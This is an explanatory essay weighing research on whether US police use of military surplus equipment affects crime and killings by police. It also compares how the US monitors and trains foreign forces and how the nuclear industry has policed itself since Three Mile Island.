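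Delehanty and colleagues argued that after officers acquire military equipment, they pick up military language and values, form special units and plan operations as soldiers would. They compared this to the "Law of the Instrument", the tendency of people who have a particular tool to use it on problems that call for a different one. Their argument implies that the equipment itself reduces safety competence by weakening restraint.

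The four states have only about fifty counties between them, and killings by police are rare, so a few deaths could change the result. *Police Militarization and the Use of Lethal Force* (Lawson, 2019) used a much larger sample of over 11,000 observations, each covering one agency for one quarter of a year. Lawson also found that agencies with more surplus equipment killed more suspects. In a Route Fifty commentary, *Police with Lots of Military Gear Kill Civilians More Often* (2020), one of the researchers on the four-state paper described this as confirmation. But Koslicki, Willits and Brooks noted in *Fatal outcomes of militarization* (2021) that Lawson's result was not significant in a zero-inflation model, a type of model for data in which most entries are zero.

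### An inventory mistaken for a history

Much of the early research used the inventory that journalists obtained in 2014. Eldes and Lowande counted 14 published or working papers on the programme's effects between 2015 and 2019, seven of which directly cited the journalists' data. The inventory listed only what police held in 2014, so it left out anything that a department had already returned, destroyed or passed to another department. Researchers still used the shipping dates to reconstruct what each department had held in earlier years.

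A hypothetical example shows how this can go wrong. A small county's police department has held ten surplus rifles since 2008. In 2011 it returns them and receives ten newer ones. A large factory reopens that year, more people find work, and crime falls from 500 offences a year to 450. The 2014 inventory lists only the newer rifles, with a shipping date of 2011.

| Year | Rifles the department held | Rifles in the reconstructed history | Crimes |
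|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| 2010 | 10 | 0 | 500 |
| 2011 | 10 | 10 | 450 |
| 2012 | 10 | 10 | 450 |

The reconstructed history makes it look as if ten rifles arrived and prevented 50 crimes a year, although the number of rifles never changed. Errors like this would tend to cancel out across thousands of counties if equipment returns were unrelated to crime. But new police chiefs might return equipment and improve patrols in the same year, which would repeat the same error in many counties.

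In *Police demilitarization and violent crime* (2020), Lowande traced individual items through 22 versions of the inventory, using 3.8 million archived records, to check how much equipment disappears from it. Departments returned or destroyed about one in five weapons within five years, and these losses were not random, because they were associated with policing outcomes. In a typical quarter, more than 15,000 controlled items vanished from agencies' inventories, according to the University of Michigan's *Seizing military weapons does not increase violent crime nor risk police safety* (2020). Lowande concluded that studies showing a fall in crime were unreliable. The same problems affect studies that link the equipment to police violence.

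An instrumental variable does not necessarily solve this problem. Bove and Gavrilova weighted each county by how often it had received equipment, but they took that frequency from the same records, so a county that had returned its early deliveries would look like an infrequent recipient.

Combining police departments' data by county can create a false effect even when the records are perfect. Suppose the invented county has a city force and a suburban force. In 2011 the suburb receives an armoured truck, and its crime stays at 100 offences a year. The city receives no equipment, but it puts more officers on patrol, and its crime falls from 400 offences to 350. The county's total falls from 500 to 450 in the year the truck arrives, so a county-level study would attribute the drop to the truck, even though it occurred entirely in the city, which had no truck.

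Gunderson, Cohen and colleagues (2021) tested for both problems in *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment*. They first repeated the two economics papers' analyses with the 2014 data and got the same results. They then used newer records for individual agencies, available because the Obama administration had required more frequent inventories, and found no evidence that the equipment reduced crime. Emory University's *Militarizing police does not reduce crime, new Emory data analysis finds* describes these steps. The two sets of records were also inconsistent. According to LSU's *New Study Findings* (2020), some counties were listed as having received weapons in the 2014 release but not the 2018 one, and others appeared as recipients only in 2018.

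This removes the main evidence for a fall in crime, but it doesn't prove that the equipment has no effect. Better analysis can't recover the missing data from before 2014, because the federal government did not keep inventories from those years and many police departments have limited records.

### What happened when police had to give equipment back

Lowande used the recall that followed the 2015 executive order to study the equipment without reconstructing its early history. Several hundred departments had to return items, while others kept similar ones. Lowande measured how crime changed in the first group after the recall and subtracted the change in the second, a method called difference-in-differences. If violent crime rose by 3% in both groups, for instance, the estimated effect of losing the equipment would be zero, whatever caused the rise.

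In *Re-evaluating police militarization* (2021), a commentary on this research, the political scientist Jonathan Mummolo explained why the comparison was credible. The order took effect suddenly, most departments complied, and some were exempt for arbitrary reasons probably unrelated to crime. For example, departments had to give up tracked armoured vehicles but could keep wheeled ones.

Lowande found negligible or undetectable effects on violent crime and officer safety. Eldes and Lowande had already reached the same conclusion about Michigan, where they were on a team trying to reconstruct the state's records.

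This is good evidence against the warning that taking back the banned items would endanger officers or the public, but it covers only a small part of the programme. The government recovered fewer than 2,000 items, most of them bayonets, while police kept tens of thousands of firearms. Few people would expect the return of bayonets to increase robberies. Lowande appropriately concluded only that federal reforms on a similar scale would be unlikely to cause the harms that supporters of the transfers predicted.

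The recall also provides little evidence about whether equipment makes police less restrained. Lowande's findings concern crime and officer safety, not how often police kill people. If a military vehicle changes a department's habits, the new habits may also persist after the vehicle is gone. Officers who served warrants from one for three years might keep serving them in much the same way from a van.

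### Tactical teams and their search warrants

Mummolo's earlier paper, *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime* (2018), studied SWAT (special weapons and tactics) teams instead of using the inventory. These police units use military-style equipment and often receive advanced combat training. A department that forms one has usually made a larger commitment to military methods than a department that accepts a few rifles.

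The national data covered roughly 9,000 agencies in 2000, 2004 and 2008, and about 29% of them gained or lost a SWAT team in that time. Mummolo compared each agency with itself over time and found that violent crime was 6.5% higher after an agency obtained a team. Once the analysis allowed each agency to have its own trend, the increase shrank to 4.3% and was no longer statistically significant. Mummolo found no evidence that a team made officers less likely to be killed or assaulted.

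Maryland has a rarer kind of data because a state law required every agency to record every SWAT deployment in the same way. Agencies recorded about 8,200 deployments from fiscal year 2010 to 2014. Just over 91% were to serve search warrants, and fewer than 5% were for a "barricade", typically an armed suspect refusing to surrender. Officers forced their way in on 68% of deployments, and someone fired a shot on 1.2%. A person died in roughly nine deployments. Teams went more often to areas with larger shares of Black residents. In three large agencies with detailed crime data, that pattern remained after Mummolo accounted for local crime, income, education and unemployment.

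In the main Maryland analysis, more deployments brought no detectable change in crime or officer safety. Mummolo did find a slight drop in assaults on officers when giving larger agencies more weight, so the Maryland result is less firm than the national one.

These records are unusually direct evidence about restraint. Units trained for the most dangerous emergencies were deployed almost entirely for searches. Some of those searches may have justified a SWAT team, since police sometimes expect to find armed people inside, but the published categories do not separate them from the rest. The records also do not show how much of the teams' equipment was military surplus. The 91% could be calculated only because state law required reporting, and that law has since expired.

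### The case that equipment makes police more dangerous

The strongest evidence of harm comes from Masera (2021), *Police safety, killings by the police, and the militarization of US law enforcement*. Like Harris and colleagues, Masera relied on the cost of collecting equipment from a distant storage site. But the storage sites are on military bases, and police departments near bases differ from others. For example, they serve larger populations and have more crime. Masera therefore compared departments within 20 kilometres of a base with a storage site to departments within 20 kilometres of a base without one.

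Before 2010, departments near storage sites were broadly similar to the comparison group. Then US forces began to leave Iraq and Afghanistan, and large amounts of equipment became surplus. By 2014, the departments near storage sites had acquired $1.76 more in equipment per resident than the comparison group.

Masera estimated that each extra dollar per resident led police to kill 0.76 more people per million with firearms. That amounts to 64 additional deaths a year across the country, or 8.4% of firearm killings by police after 2010. Masera's standard error implies a wide 95% range of roughly 8 to 120 deaths a year. Deaths involving police vehicles did not increase, nor did accidents or suicides during encounters with police. Masera took this as a tentative sign that officers were not simply carrying out more operations.

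Officers also seemed to be less safe. Masera attributed 12,440 assaults on officers and 2,653 injuries a year to the equipment. The extra assaults mostly occurred when officers answered disturbance calls or made arrests. The injury figures are inconsistent. Masera gives the increase as 12.8% and the annual average as 12,655 injuries, but 2,653 is about 21% of that average.

Masera also used records of individual departments, which avoids the county problem, but calculated each department's stock by adding up everything it had received, the practice Lowande criticised. Distance may make the error worse, because returning equipment costs departments near a storage site less, so they may return more of it. Missing returns would distort the estimated effect of each dollar of equipment, but they would not explain why killings rose more near storage sites than near other bases.

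The disagreement is also partly about data on deaths. Police do not have to report killings to the federal government, and official sources have recorded at most about half of them. Later researchers mostly used databases such as Fatal Encounters, which volunteers and journalists compile from public information.

| Study | Data on deaths | What it compared | Result for killings by police |
|---|---|---|---|
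| Bove and Gavrilova | Official | Counties | No effect |
| Harris and colleagues | Official | Counties | No increase |
| Delehanty and colleagues | Crowdsourced | Counties in four states | Increase |
| Lawson | Crowdsourced | Agencies | Increase, but not in every model |
| Masera | Crowdsourced | Agencies | Increase of about 64 a year |
| Koslicki and colleagues | Crowdsourced, then checked | City police agencies | Small increase that disappears when agencies are grouped by size |

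The origin of the official figures is uncertain. Bove and Gavrilova named an FBI database of attacks on officers as their source, but Koslicki and colleagues point out that it does not record suspects' deaths. Harris and colleagues said they got their figures from Bove and Gavrilova.

The choice of data explains only part of the disagreement. Masera reran the analyses in both economics papers with the Fatal Encounters data and still found no significant effect on killings. The increase became statistically significant only when Masera combined the newer data with the comparison between bases.

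Koslicki and colleagues show that the results depend heavily on how the data are prepared. They removed deaths from the Fatal Encounters database that most researchers would not count as police use of force, and they separated military items from general goods. In the raw data, agencies with more valuable equipment killed slightly fewer people. In the cleaned data that relationship vanished, and agencies with more items killed somewhat more people. This second relationship disappeared when they analysed agencies of different sizes separately. Size may have produced the overall pattern, since a big department tends to have both more equipment and more encounters that end in death. But splitting the agencies into smaller groups also makes a real effect harder to detect.

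The effect on crime is not fully settled either. In a companion paper, Masera found that violent crime fell in areas that acquired more equipment, partly because some of the crime moved to neighbouring areas. Gunderson and colleagues found no such benefit, but anyone who accepts Masera's method as evidence of more killings also has to consider its evidence of less crime.

### Does equipment change conduct, or do forceful departments ask for it?

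Departments choose whether to request surplus equipment, so those that already favour force may request more, and there is good evidence that they do. Burkhardt and Baker (2018), cited by Koslicki and colleagues, used agencies' special units and body-armour policies to identify those with "warrior" tendencies, and found that these agencies were significantly more likely to acquire a mine-resistant truck. Ramey and Steidley (2018) found that agencies were more likely to obtain equipment where violent crime was high and where Black residents made up a larger share of the population.

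Delehanty and colleagues knew that earlier violence might prompt departments to request equipment, which would bias their results, so they repeated the analysis with the number of dogs killed by police. Departments do not request armoured trucks because their officers have shot dogs, yet Newsweek reported that dog killings also increased with surplus equipment. This is a clever check for that bias, but it does not rule out a common cause. A department whose officers are quick to shoot might kill more dogs, kill more people and order more trucks, even if the trucks had no effect.

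Masera's comparison handles this problem better, because a department's distance from a storage site should have little to do with its attitude to force. If killings rise more near storage sites than near other bases, the kind of department that applies for equipment is less likely to be the explanation. Harris and colleagues also used distance and found no increase in suspects' deaths, but they had poorer data on deaths and did not separate storage sites from other military bases.

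Different kinds of equipment also seem to have different effects, which a general theory of militarised culture does not easily explain. According to Cole's (2021) summary for Oregon legislators, Carriere and Encinosa (2017) found fewer assaults on officers where police had acquired armour and military clothing, more where they had acquired surveillance equipment and robots, and no significant relationship for guns. Ajilore found that agencies used force less often after obtaining military vehicles, while agencies with SWAT teams used it more. This may be because vehicles mainly protect the officers inside them, while a SWAT team is a permanent unit whose members need work to do.

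Together, the studies make it likely that departments inclined towards force seek out more equipment. It remains possible that the equipment then makes some of those departments more violent. Masera's results are the best evidence for this, but they have a wide margin of error and rely on incomplete records. Both explanations could be true, since a sheriff who likes aggressive raids may order an armoured truck and then carry out more raids because it is available.

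### Training

In 2014, a White House review concluded that these programmes could facilitate excessive force when police lacked adequate training, made poor decisions or misused the equipment. If so, the harm should be concentrated in poorly trained departments, and better training should reduce it. None of the studies described here tested either prediction.

These studies do not measure officers' training directly. Bove and Gavrilova control for poverty, income, unemployment, population, sex, race and age. Training appears in their data only as "training aid", which they group with clothing and night-vision equipment. Masera compares departments by location, and Delehanty and colleagues adjust for features of the county rather than of its police. Mummolo comes closest, since SWAT teams often receive special training, but the national data record only whether an agency had a team, not how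 long its officers trained or whether anyone taught them when not to deploy it.

The main data on killings also end in 2014, before the annual training certificate existed, so researchers cannot use them to study its effect. Later data would not let them compare recipients with and without a certificate, because every recipient has to provide one. Researchers would need to know what the training covered, how many hours officers spent on it and what they did with the equipment afterwards.

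Records of the equipment have improved. *1033 Program data for studying Policing and militarization* introduced an open database in response to recommendations Koslicki published in 2023. The database draws on appropriate sources and sorts the equipment into categories, which should help other researchers avoid some of the mistakes that followed the 2014 release. The article also acknowledges that little is known about how police use the equipment.

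## Arms and training for foreign forces

The US military often supplies foreign armies with both weapons and training, whereas it gives police departments surplus rifles without training the officers who will carry them. Between 1999 and 2016, the United States spent almost $15 billion training more than 2.3 million foreign military students (Joyce, *Rethinking How the United States Trains Foreign Militaries*, 2022). US law requires programmes that build up foreign forces to include some teaching on human rights, the law of war and civilian control of the military. These programmes therefore provide a test of whether a supplier can teach restraint to the forces it arms.

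### Checks on weapons and on units

In end-use monitoring, a supplier checks whether the recipient still has a transferred item, keeps it secure and uses it as agreed. The Arms Export Control Act authorises such checks on weapons that the US government sells, leases or gives to other countries, including surplus weapons. The Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA), which manages these transfers for the Pentagon, runs the checks under its Golden Sentry programme. The State Department monitors weapons that companies sell directly to foreign buyers.

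Sensitive items need "enhanced" monitoring, which the DoD Office of Inspector General's *Follow-up Evaluation of Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles Provided to Ukraine* (2024) describes in detail. A launcher for Javelin anti-tank missiles, for example, costs about $196,000. Before shipping one, the US Army sends its serial number to the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA). US staff assess whether the recipient's storage site is secure. Someone must check the serial number within 90 days of the launcher's entry in DSCA's database, and at least once a year after that. The recipient needs written consent from the State Department to give the launcher to anyone else or use it for a different purpose.

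Golden Sentry's stated aims include proper use, but the enhanced checks, like those on surplus police rifles, mainly concern custody.

The Leahy laws forbid US assistance to a unit of a foreign security force if there is credible information that the unit has committed a gross violation of human rights, such as torture, rape or extrajudicial killing. They are named after Senator Patrick Leahy, who introduced the first version in the 1990s. One law applies to the State Department and the other to the Defense Department. Before aid begins, US officials search government files, news reports and human rights groups' findings for allegations against the unit and often its commander.

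If soldiers from one battalion shoot three prisoners and the US embassy finds the reports credible, that battalion loses its US training and equipment, while a neighbouring battalion with a clean record keeps both. The first battalion can qualify again if its government takes effective steps to bring the killers to justice. The defence law also has exceptions, including one for disaster relief, and the Secretary of Defense can waive the ban in extraordinary circumstances.

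These laws tie access to conduct more directly than the police programme does. A good record among approved units would not prove that US aid had improved them, and a unit may have a clean record only because nobody has investigated it. The US government also does not apply the laws to weapons a country buys with its own money, so a government could still buy rifles for a battalion that lost its aid.

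### Counting missiles in Ukraine

Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 made enhanced monitoring very difficult. The US embassy in Kyiv closed, and thousands of sensitive items entered the country before US staff could return to count them. The inspector general's *Evaluation of the DoD's Enhanced End-Use Monitoring of Defense Articles* (January 2024) found that Ukraine had received sensitive items worth $1.69 billion by June 2023, and that 60% of them were overdue for a count.

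An overdue item is not necessarily missing. In 2022 and 2023 Ukrainian forces did not record the serial numbers of the Javelin and Stinger missiles they fired, so a missile could stay on the list as uncounted after it had been used. The supplier was also at fault, because US military departments did not always report serial numbers before shipping weapons, and DSCA sometimes entered them late.

The December 2024 follow-up found a large improvement. By May 2024, only 12% of the items were overdue, although their total value had grown to $2.61 billion. DSCA had changed its rules in December 2022 so that a country at war could count its own weapons and report the results. Ukraine began sending quarterly inventories, which US staff compared with their database. Each record contained serial numbers missing from the other. The staff also removed from the overdue list missiles that soldiers had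 fired or lost.

This is good evidence that a recipient can improve its controls after the weapons arrive, even during a war. However, Ukraine and its supplier improved their record-keeping at the same time, and the figures do not separate the two effects. Some of the improvement also came from catching up on old paperwork. Of the items that Ukraine reported in early 2024 as used, lost or destroyed, 49% were already gone by October 2023. Because Ukraine reports its own inventory, the United States must also trust counts that its own staff often cannot repeat.

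Weapons that reach Ukraine through a third country are harder to track. An ally that bought Stinger missiles from the United States can pass them on if the State Department agrees, but the State and Defense Departments had no process for notifying the US offices in both countries of each approval. The DoD Office of Inspector General found no inventory data for 30% of the sensitive items that arrived this way. It recommended making one body responsible for these notifications, and the Defense Security Cooperation Agency (DSCA) agreed with the intent. The State Department's inspector general also found that the Kyiv embassy had made only limited in-person checks, according to the trade newsletter WTTL.

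Monitoring also depends on the recipient's survival. The United States gave Afghan forces more than 600,000 weapons, 300 aircraft and 80,000 vehicles, according to *Why the Afghan Security Forces Collapsed* (2023), a report by the US Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR). SIGAR had found in 2020 that the Defense Department was not meeting its own requirements for monitoring sensitive equipment. When the Afghan government fell in August 2021, the Taliban seized US-supplied weapons and aircraft and used them in its operations. The United States recovered some of the aircraft but could not inspect or recall the rest.

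### Training and coups

Training foreign officers may make coups more likely, although its supporters expect officers to return home with more respect for elected governments. Savage and Caverley (2017), in *When human capital threatens the Capitol*, compared countries between 1970 and 2009 by the number of officers the United States had trained. They found that countries where it had trained more officers had more military-backed coup attempts.

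Savage's *Europe is training military forces in weak states* reports that the risk of a coup roughly doubled in countries that received training, from 1% to 2% a year in the average case. Across fifty such countries, that would mean about ten coups in a decade instead of five, and most of the countries would still have none.

Savage and Caverley explain the link between foreign training and coups by the balance of power between an army and its government. If a government receives trucks or money for its army, it can spend what it saves on a presidential guard to protect itself from that army. It cannot do the same with training, because the skills belong to the officers. On this account, officers may sincerely accept what their instructors say about democracy and still come home better able to overthrow a government.

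The main difficulty is again selection, because the United States often trains armies in unstable countries, where coups are more likely anyway. Savage and Caverley describe the link between training and coups as robust, but a statistical comparison can adjust only for the kinds of instability that researchers have measured.

A count of trained officers also leaves out what they learned. A pilot on a helicopter course and a colonel studying the law of war each add one to the total. In *Foreign Training, Course Content, and Political Militarization*, Scharpf and Savage (2025) criticise earlier research for paying little attention to course content. They also argue that a focus on coups misses subtler ways in which soldiers influence politics.

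Other studies have found benefits. *Constructivist Implications of Material Power* (Atkinson, 2006) found that countries with more contact with the US military between 1972 and 2000 tended to become more liberal. *US Professional Military Education and Democratization Abroad* (Ruby and Gibler, 2010) linked the education of foreign officers in the United States to democratisation in their home countries. Selection could explain these results too, since a government that already plans to reform its army may send more officers to American colleges. The findings are also compatible with Savage and Caverley's, since a long course for senior officers could encourage democratic habits while the rest of the training made armies more powerful.

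### What Liberian soldiers learned

After Liberia's civil war ended in 2003, the United States rebuilt the country's army from scratch. The programme's designers thought most Liberians already knew how to fire an assault rifle, but not when to fire it or at whom. So the first recruits, in 2006, spent three weeks studying the laws of war, human rights and the army's duties to civilian leaders. The State Department cut that course after the first group of recruits to save money, though later groups still received some teaching on these subjects.

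Joyce (2022), in *Soldiers' Dilemma*, tested what happens when two of these lessons conflict. Soldiers had learned to respect human rights and to obey civilian leaders, but a civilian leader may order them to attack civilians. In December 2017 a local survey firm interviewed 270 soldiers, about 15% of the army, drawn at random from unit rosters. Just under half, randomly chosen, heard a story in which business owners strike over a tariff increase and people protest in the streets. In the story, the police are managing the protests, but the president orders the army to stop them, and the army's commander refuses.

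The other soldiers answered a question about peacekeeping instead. Everyone then rated, from 1 to 4, how much they agreed that the army should put the people's security above the government's. They also answered questions about democracy and military rule.

In a 2021 draft of the article, Joyce reported that the story lowered the average rating for protecting the people by nearly a quarter of a point. Soldiers who heard it were also about twice as likely to choose an answer that put the army's unity or success first. Their support for democracy did not detectably change.

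The results for training were mixed. Among soldiers who had not heard the story, those from the earlier classes, which had received more US training, were more supportive of human rights and democracy, which suggests that the teaching had worked. But among soldiers with US training, those who heard the story gave human rights clearly less priority than those who did not. Joyce argues that when human rights conflict with loyalty to the army, soldiers fall back on loyalty, which training also strengthens.

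Several features of the study make this conclusion tentative:

- Only 49 of the soldiers had no US training, and just 22 of those heard the story.
- Soldiers with US training had also served longer, so their loyalty to the army may have come from years of service.
- The two groups chose between differently worded answers about the army's unity, which makes that comparison less reliable.
- In the story, the commander refuses to send soldiers against the protesters. A soldier who says that the army should stick together and follow its commander is therefore backing the restrained choice in this case.

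Also, the survey measured only attitudes, so nobody knows how the same soldiers would act in front of a real crowd. When Joyce asked two Liberian officers what they would do if the two duties conflicted, they cited Egypt, whose army promised in 2011 not to fire on protesters. Two years later, that army overthrew an elected president, and human rights abuses rose sharply.

Joyce recommends telling trainees plainly which duty comes first. The official US position is that duty to people comes before duty to governments, but instructors rarely convey this clearly. A Defense Department official described American advice on illegal orders as "54 different answers".

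Even successful teaching may not last. In Joyce's survey, support for these norms faded quickly among soldiers with less training. The Liberian army's institutions were also weak. In 2017 it had no working system of military justice. A visiting US team found one working computer on the training base and none of the earlier course materials, so later recruits could not learn from them. Joyce therefore wants the United States to put at least as much effort into building institutions as into training individual soldiers.

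### The Afghan air force and its contractors

In Afghanistan, the missing competence was mostly technical. From 2010 the United States spent more than $8.5 billion on the country's air forces, according to SIGAR's *Afghan Air Forces* (2022), the public version of a January 2021 audit. By May 2020 US and allied programmes had trained 509 pilots but only 151 aircraft maintainers. American contractors did most of the maintenance on every type of aircraft except the Mi-17, a Russian-made helicopter that Afghan mechanics knew well.

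| Aircraft | Share of maintenance that Afghans did in early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Mi-17 helicopter | 95% |
| C-208 and AC-208 light aeroplanes | 40% |
| C-130 transport aeroplane, A-29 attack aeroplane, MD-530 and UH-60 Black Hawk helicopters | 30% or less |

The audit describes how this dependence continued. The maintenance courses followed a model that normally takes about 900 hours, but Afghan students got 600. They were supposed to complete the other 300 at a centre in Kabul, which opened late and then lost more time to the pandemic. Many contractors were also meant to mentor Afghan mechanics, but they concentrated on getting aircraft ready for the next mission, which left the mechanics with less practice.

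Staff lists overstated the air force's abilities. In September 2019 the air force had 152 people in Black Hawk maintenance posts, but contractors did all the work on those helicopters. US advisers said the air force had put some people in maintenance posts only for the pay. The US-led command that advised the air force had also not made training a priority for 86% of the air force's personnel, including those in logistics, finance and human resources.

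Senior Afghan officials also showed little restraint in how they used aircraft. They often bypassed the normal process to send the Special Mission Wing, a separate unit for special operations, on general support flights because they trusted it more than the regular air force. NATO's special operations command classed 48% of the wing's flights in January and February 2020 as misuse of this kind. The advisers had no control over the officials who ordered these flights.

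Contractor support for the two forces cost about $705 million in the 2020 fiscal year. In its final report, from December 2025, SIGAR calculated that 48% of US spending on all the Afghan security forces went on sustaining them and 12% on training and operations.

The Defense Department pointed out that any modern air force needs some outside support, so using contractors is not itself a sign of failure. But the Afghan air force lost that support long before it was ready. US planners did not expect it to be self-sufficient until at least 2030, but the agreement the United States signed with the Taliban in February 2020 required contractors to leave within 14 months. The January 2021 audit recommended completing a plan for their departure. In March, SIGAR's head, John Sopko, quoted US advisers as saying that no Afghan aircraft could remain effective in combat for more than a few months without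 contractors (Janes, 2021).

The United States withdrew the Afghan Air Force's on-site maintenance contractors in May 2021. The readiness rate of the Black Hawk fleet fell from 77% in April and May to 39% in June, according to *After US Withdrawal, Can Afghan Air Force Keep Planes Flying?* (2021). Heavy use contributed to the decline. The air force carried out 491 attacks in June and flew every type of aircraft at least 25% beyond the recommended maintenance interval. Sami Sadat, a former Afghan general, later said that 60% of the Black Hawks were grounded within months, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *US Set Up Afghans for Failure*.

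Besides maintenance problems, SIGAR blamed the Afghan forces' defeat on the loss of US airstrikes, collapsing morale, corruption and President Ashraf Ghani's frequent changes of commanders. But the shortage of aircraft made other weaknesses worse. The army relied on aircraft to deliver supplies because it could not move them by road quickly enough, and units complained of running short of ammunition, food and water.

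Some of those supplies may have been sitting in depots. US-funded contractors ran the computerised inventory and gave Afghan officials very little access, because the United States feared corruption. The restriction protected the records from tampering but kept Afghan forces from learning to run the system. Units in the field kept separate records on paper. After the contractors left in the summer of 2021, Afghan staff had almost no way to look up what they had or where it was.

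## Nuclear power companies after Three Mile Island

The US electricity companies that ran nuclear reactors had not designed them. They were mostly local utilities that bought their reactors from manufacturers such as Babcock & Wilcox. According to *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (Davis and Wolfram, 2011), most owned only one or two reactors during the industry's first four decades. A company with one reactor had no second plant to compare it with and few incidents of its own to learn from.

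At 4 a.m. on 28 March 1979, equipment failed at the second reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the reactor core melted.

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, usually called the Kemeny Commission after its chairman, concluded that the main problems lay with people, not equipment. The operators' mistakes had turned an incident into a serious accident, but the American Institute of Physics reported that the commission also blamed poor training, unclear procedures, the design of the control room and a failure to learn from earlier incidents. The commission held the utility, its suppliers and the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), responsible for these faults.

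According to Time's *Scathing Look at Nuclear Safety*, the Kemeny Commission found that the utility's programme for training control room operators met the NRC's regulations, but called those standards "shallow". The Commission therefore wanted stricter federal rules. It also said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, because obeying regulations does not guarantee safety.

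### How the industry polices itself

The industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), a non-profit organisation in Atlanta, later that year. Every company licensed to build or run a commercial reactor in the United States has belonged to it since. INPO describes its work in a chapter of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026. INPO has 22 members, about 375 staff, some on loan from the companies, and a budget of about $110 million, mainly from members' dues.

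A company with a single reactor goes through the same process as the largest owners, starting with training. The NRC licenses each reactor operator after a written examination and a practical test that includes a simulated control room. Trainees typically spend at least 200 hours in the simulator before they qualify, and operators then spend at least 40 hours a year in it.

The company must also get its training programmes accredited. INPO evaluates them, and a separate National Nuclear Accrediting Board decides whether they pass. Each of the board's panels has five members, and at least three must come from outside the nuclear utilities. The board reviews each programme every six years and can put it on probation or withdraw its accreditation.

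A 1993 NRC rule requires systematic training for nine categories of worker, and the NRC accepts accredited programmes as meeting the requirement. If a company loses accreditation, it has to report the circumstances to the NRC, which inspects immediately if the training process has broken down or safety is seriously affected.

About every two years, a team from INPO visits each plant. A full review involves 18 to 25 experts, including people who do the same jobs at other plants. The team watches operators handle simulated emergencies and compares the plant with standards that often go beyond federal rules. Smaller visits alternate with the full reviews. INPO expected to borrow about 650 people from the industry in 2025 for visits and other short assignments, and they can take good ideas back to their own plants.

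INPO then rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5. The ratings originated in a 1983 workshop for the industry's chief executives, according to INPO's *Convention on Nuclear Safety Report* (2007). INPO prepared indicators for every station, including a judgement of its overall performance, and gave them to each chief executive. It now gives each rating privately to the head of the plant's company, and members keep the detailed reports confidential so that staff will speak frankly to inspectors.

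The chief executives of other companies still put pressure on a weak performer. They make up most of INPO's board, and a company that resists may have to appear before them. INPO can also go to the company's own directors and, as a last resort, suspend the company's membership.

INPO, which had never needed to suspend a company, warned in 2007 that a suspended company would find it harder to get insurance, without which it could not legally run its reactor. The NRC requires at least $1.06 billion of property insurance at each reactor site. One mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), provides essentially all such cover for US nuclear utilities, according to the credit rating agency AM Best (Captive International, *Nuclear power mutual's ratings affirmed*, 2024). The companies that own NEIL have told INPO to share their evaluation reports with it, and the results affect what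 they pay.

Federal law also makes the companies pay for one another's accidents. If claims from an accident exceed $500 million, the owners of all 95 participating reactors contribute up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with one well-run reactor could therefore owe that much because of another company's mistakes.

### Sleeping operators at Peach Bottom

In the 1980s, the Philadelphia Electric Company, an INPO member that ran the Peach Bottom station in Pennsylvania, repeatedly failed to act on INPO's warnings. INPO's president, Zack Pate, described this history in a letter to the company's board in January 1988, and the company's president forwarded it to the NRC with a covering letter (Austin, 1988).

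INPO's inspectors found declining performance in December 1984 and told the chief executive. A year later they gave the plant a 5, the lowest rating. Managers reacted defensively, so INPO sent a special letter and then a team to check on progress. Pate also met the two top executives in private. After an inspection in October 1986, the rating improved to 4.

On 31 March 1987 the NRC ordered the Peach Bottom plant to shut down after reports that operators were sleeping on shift. The reports came from General Electric engineers whom the company running the plant had hired to make its operators more professional. The engineers had first told that company's managers, without success. Staff later told the company's investigators that everyone in the control room had on one occasion been asleep at once, and that operators had played video games and held rubber-band fights.

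INPO had warned about supervision and standards for more than two years, but its inspectors had not discovered that operators were sleeping on shift. They had raised the plant's rating less than five months before the shutdown. The General Electric engineers worked alongside every shift, whereas INPO's inspectors only visited, and operators had good reason to stay awake during those visits.

After the shutdown, the company's executives blamed conduct at the plant. INPO and a panel of five industry advisers blamed both that conduct and the executives. In August 1987 Pate told a board committee that any improvements were unlikely to last, and in September the plant received another rating of 5. When INPO presented its findings about head office in October, the chief executive asked why it was raising all these problems when the company had just reorganised.

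In his January letter, Pate called the situation "an embarrassment to the industry and to the nation". He asked the company to send copies to NEIL, to the plant's co-owners and to the heads of the NRC, and supplied a copy for every director. NEIL already received INPO's reports on the company's reactors as a condition of insurance.

In the covering letter, Austin told the NRC that senior management accepted full responsibility for the company's inadequate response to the problems. The company had hired 29 outsiders for its nuclear organisation, 12 of them as managers or supervisors, and was looking for another to lead it. Austin resigned five days later.

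Private warnings had not been enough, and the company made these changes only after the NRC had closed the plant and INPO had gone over the executives' heads. One owner could run a competent plant and a dangerous one at the same time. The company's other nuclear station, Limerick, was performing at least as well as the average new plant, which Pate attributed to experienced staff and good local management.

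### Fewer emergency shutdowns

The industry's record improved greatly after 1980. One common measure is the scram, a sudden shutdown of the reactor, which safety equipment can trigger automatically when it detects a problem. Another is the capacity factor, the electricity a plant generates as a share of the most it could generate. This mainly measures reliability, but a plant with frequent faults will score badly. INPO published these figures in its 2007 report and in its chapter of the 2026 national report:

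| Measure | Early 1980s | 2007 | End of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity factor | 63% at a typical plant | Median above 91% | Median above 93% |
| Automatic scrams | Six a year at a typical plant | None in a year at most plants | Recent rise after two years of record lows |
| Radiation dose to staff, all workers combined | High | About a seventh of the 1980s level | Near the lowest ever |
| Industrial accidents | Numerous | About a seventh of the 1980s rate | Near the lowest ever |

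INPO has an interest in showing success, but scrams would be hard to hide from the NRC, which also monitors them. Scrams increased in late 2023 and early 2024, and in January 2025 INPO said it would be challenging to meet its goal of halving the number of "consequential events", which can be precursors of serious ones. A year later, an INPO executive said the industry had beaten its annual targets for these events every year (Gallier, 2026, *Jeff Place on INPO’s strategy for industry growth*).

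It is hard to tell how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every US operator joined, so there are no non-members to compare them with. The NRC also began to focus more on staff training after Three Mile Island, and its 1993 rule made training a legal duty. Since the NRC relies on INPO's accreditation process to check that training, the effects of the two organisations are hard to separate.

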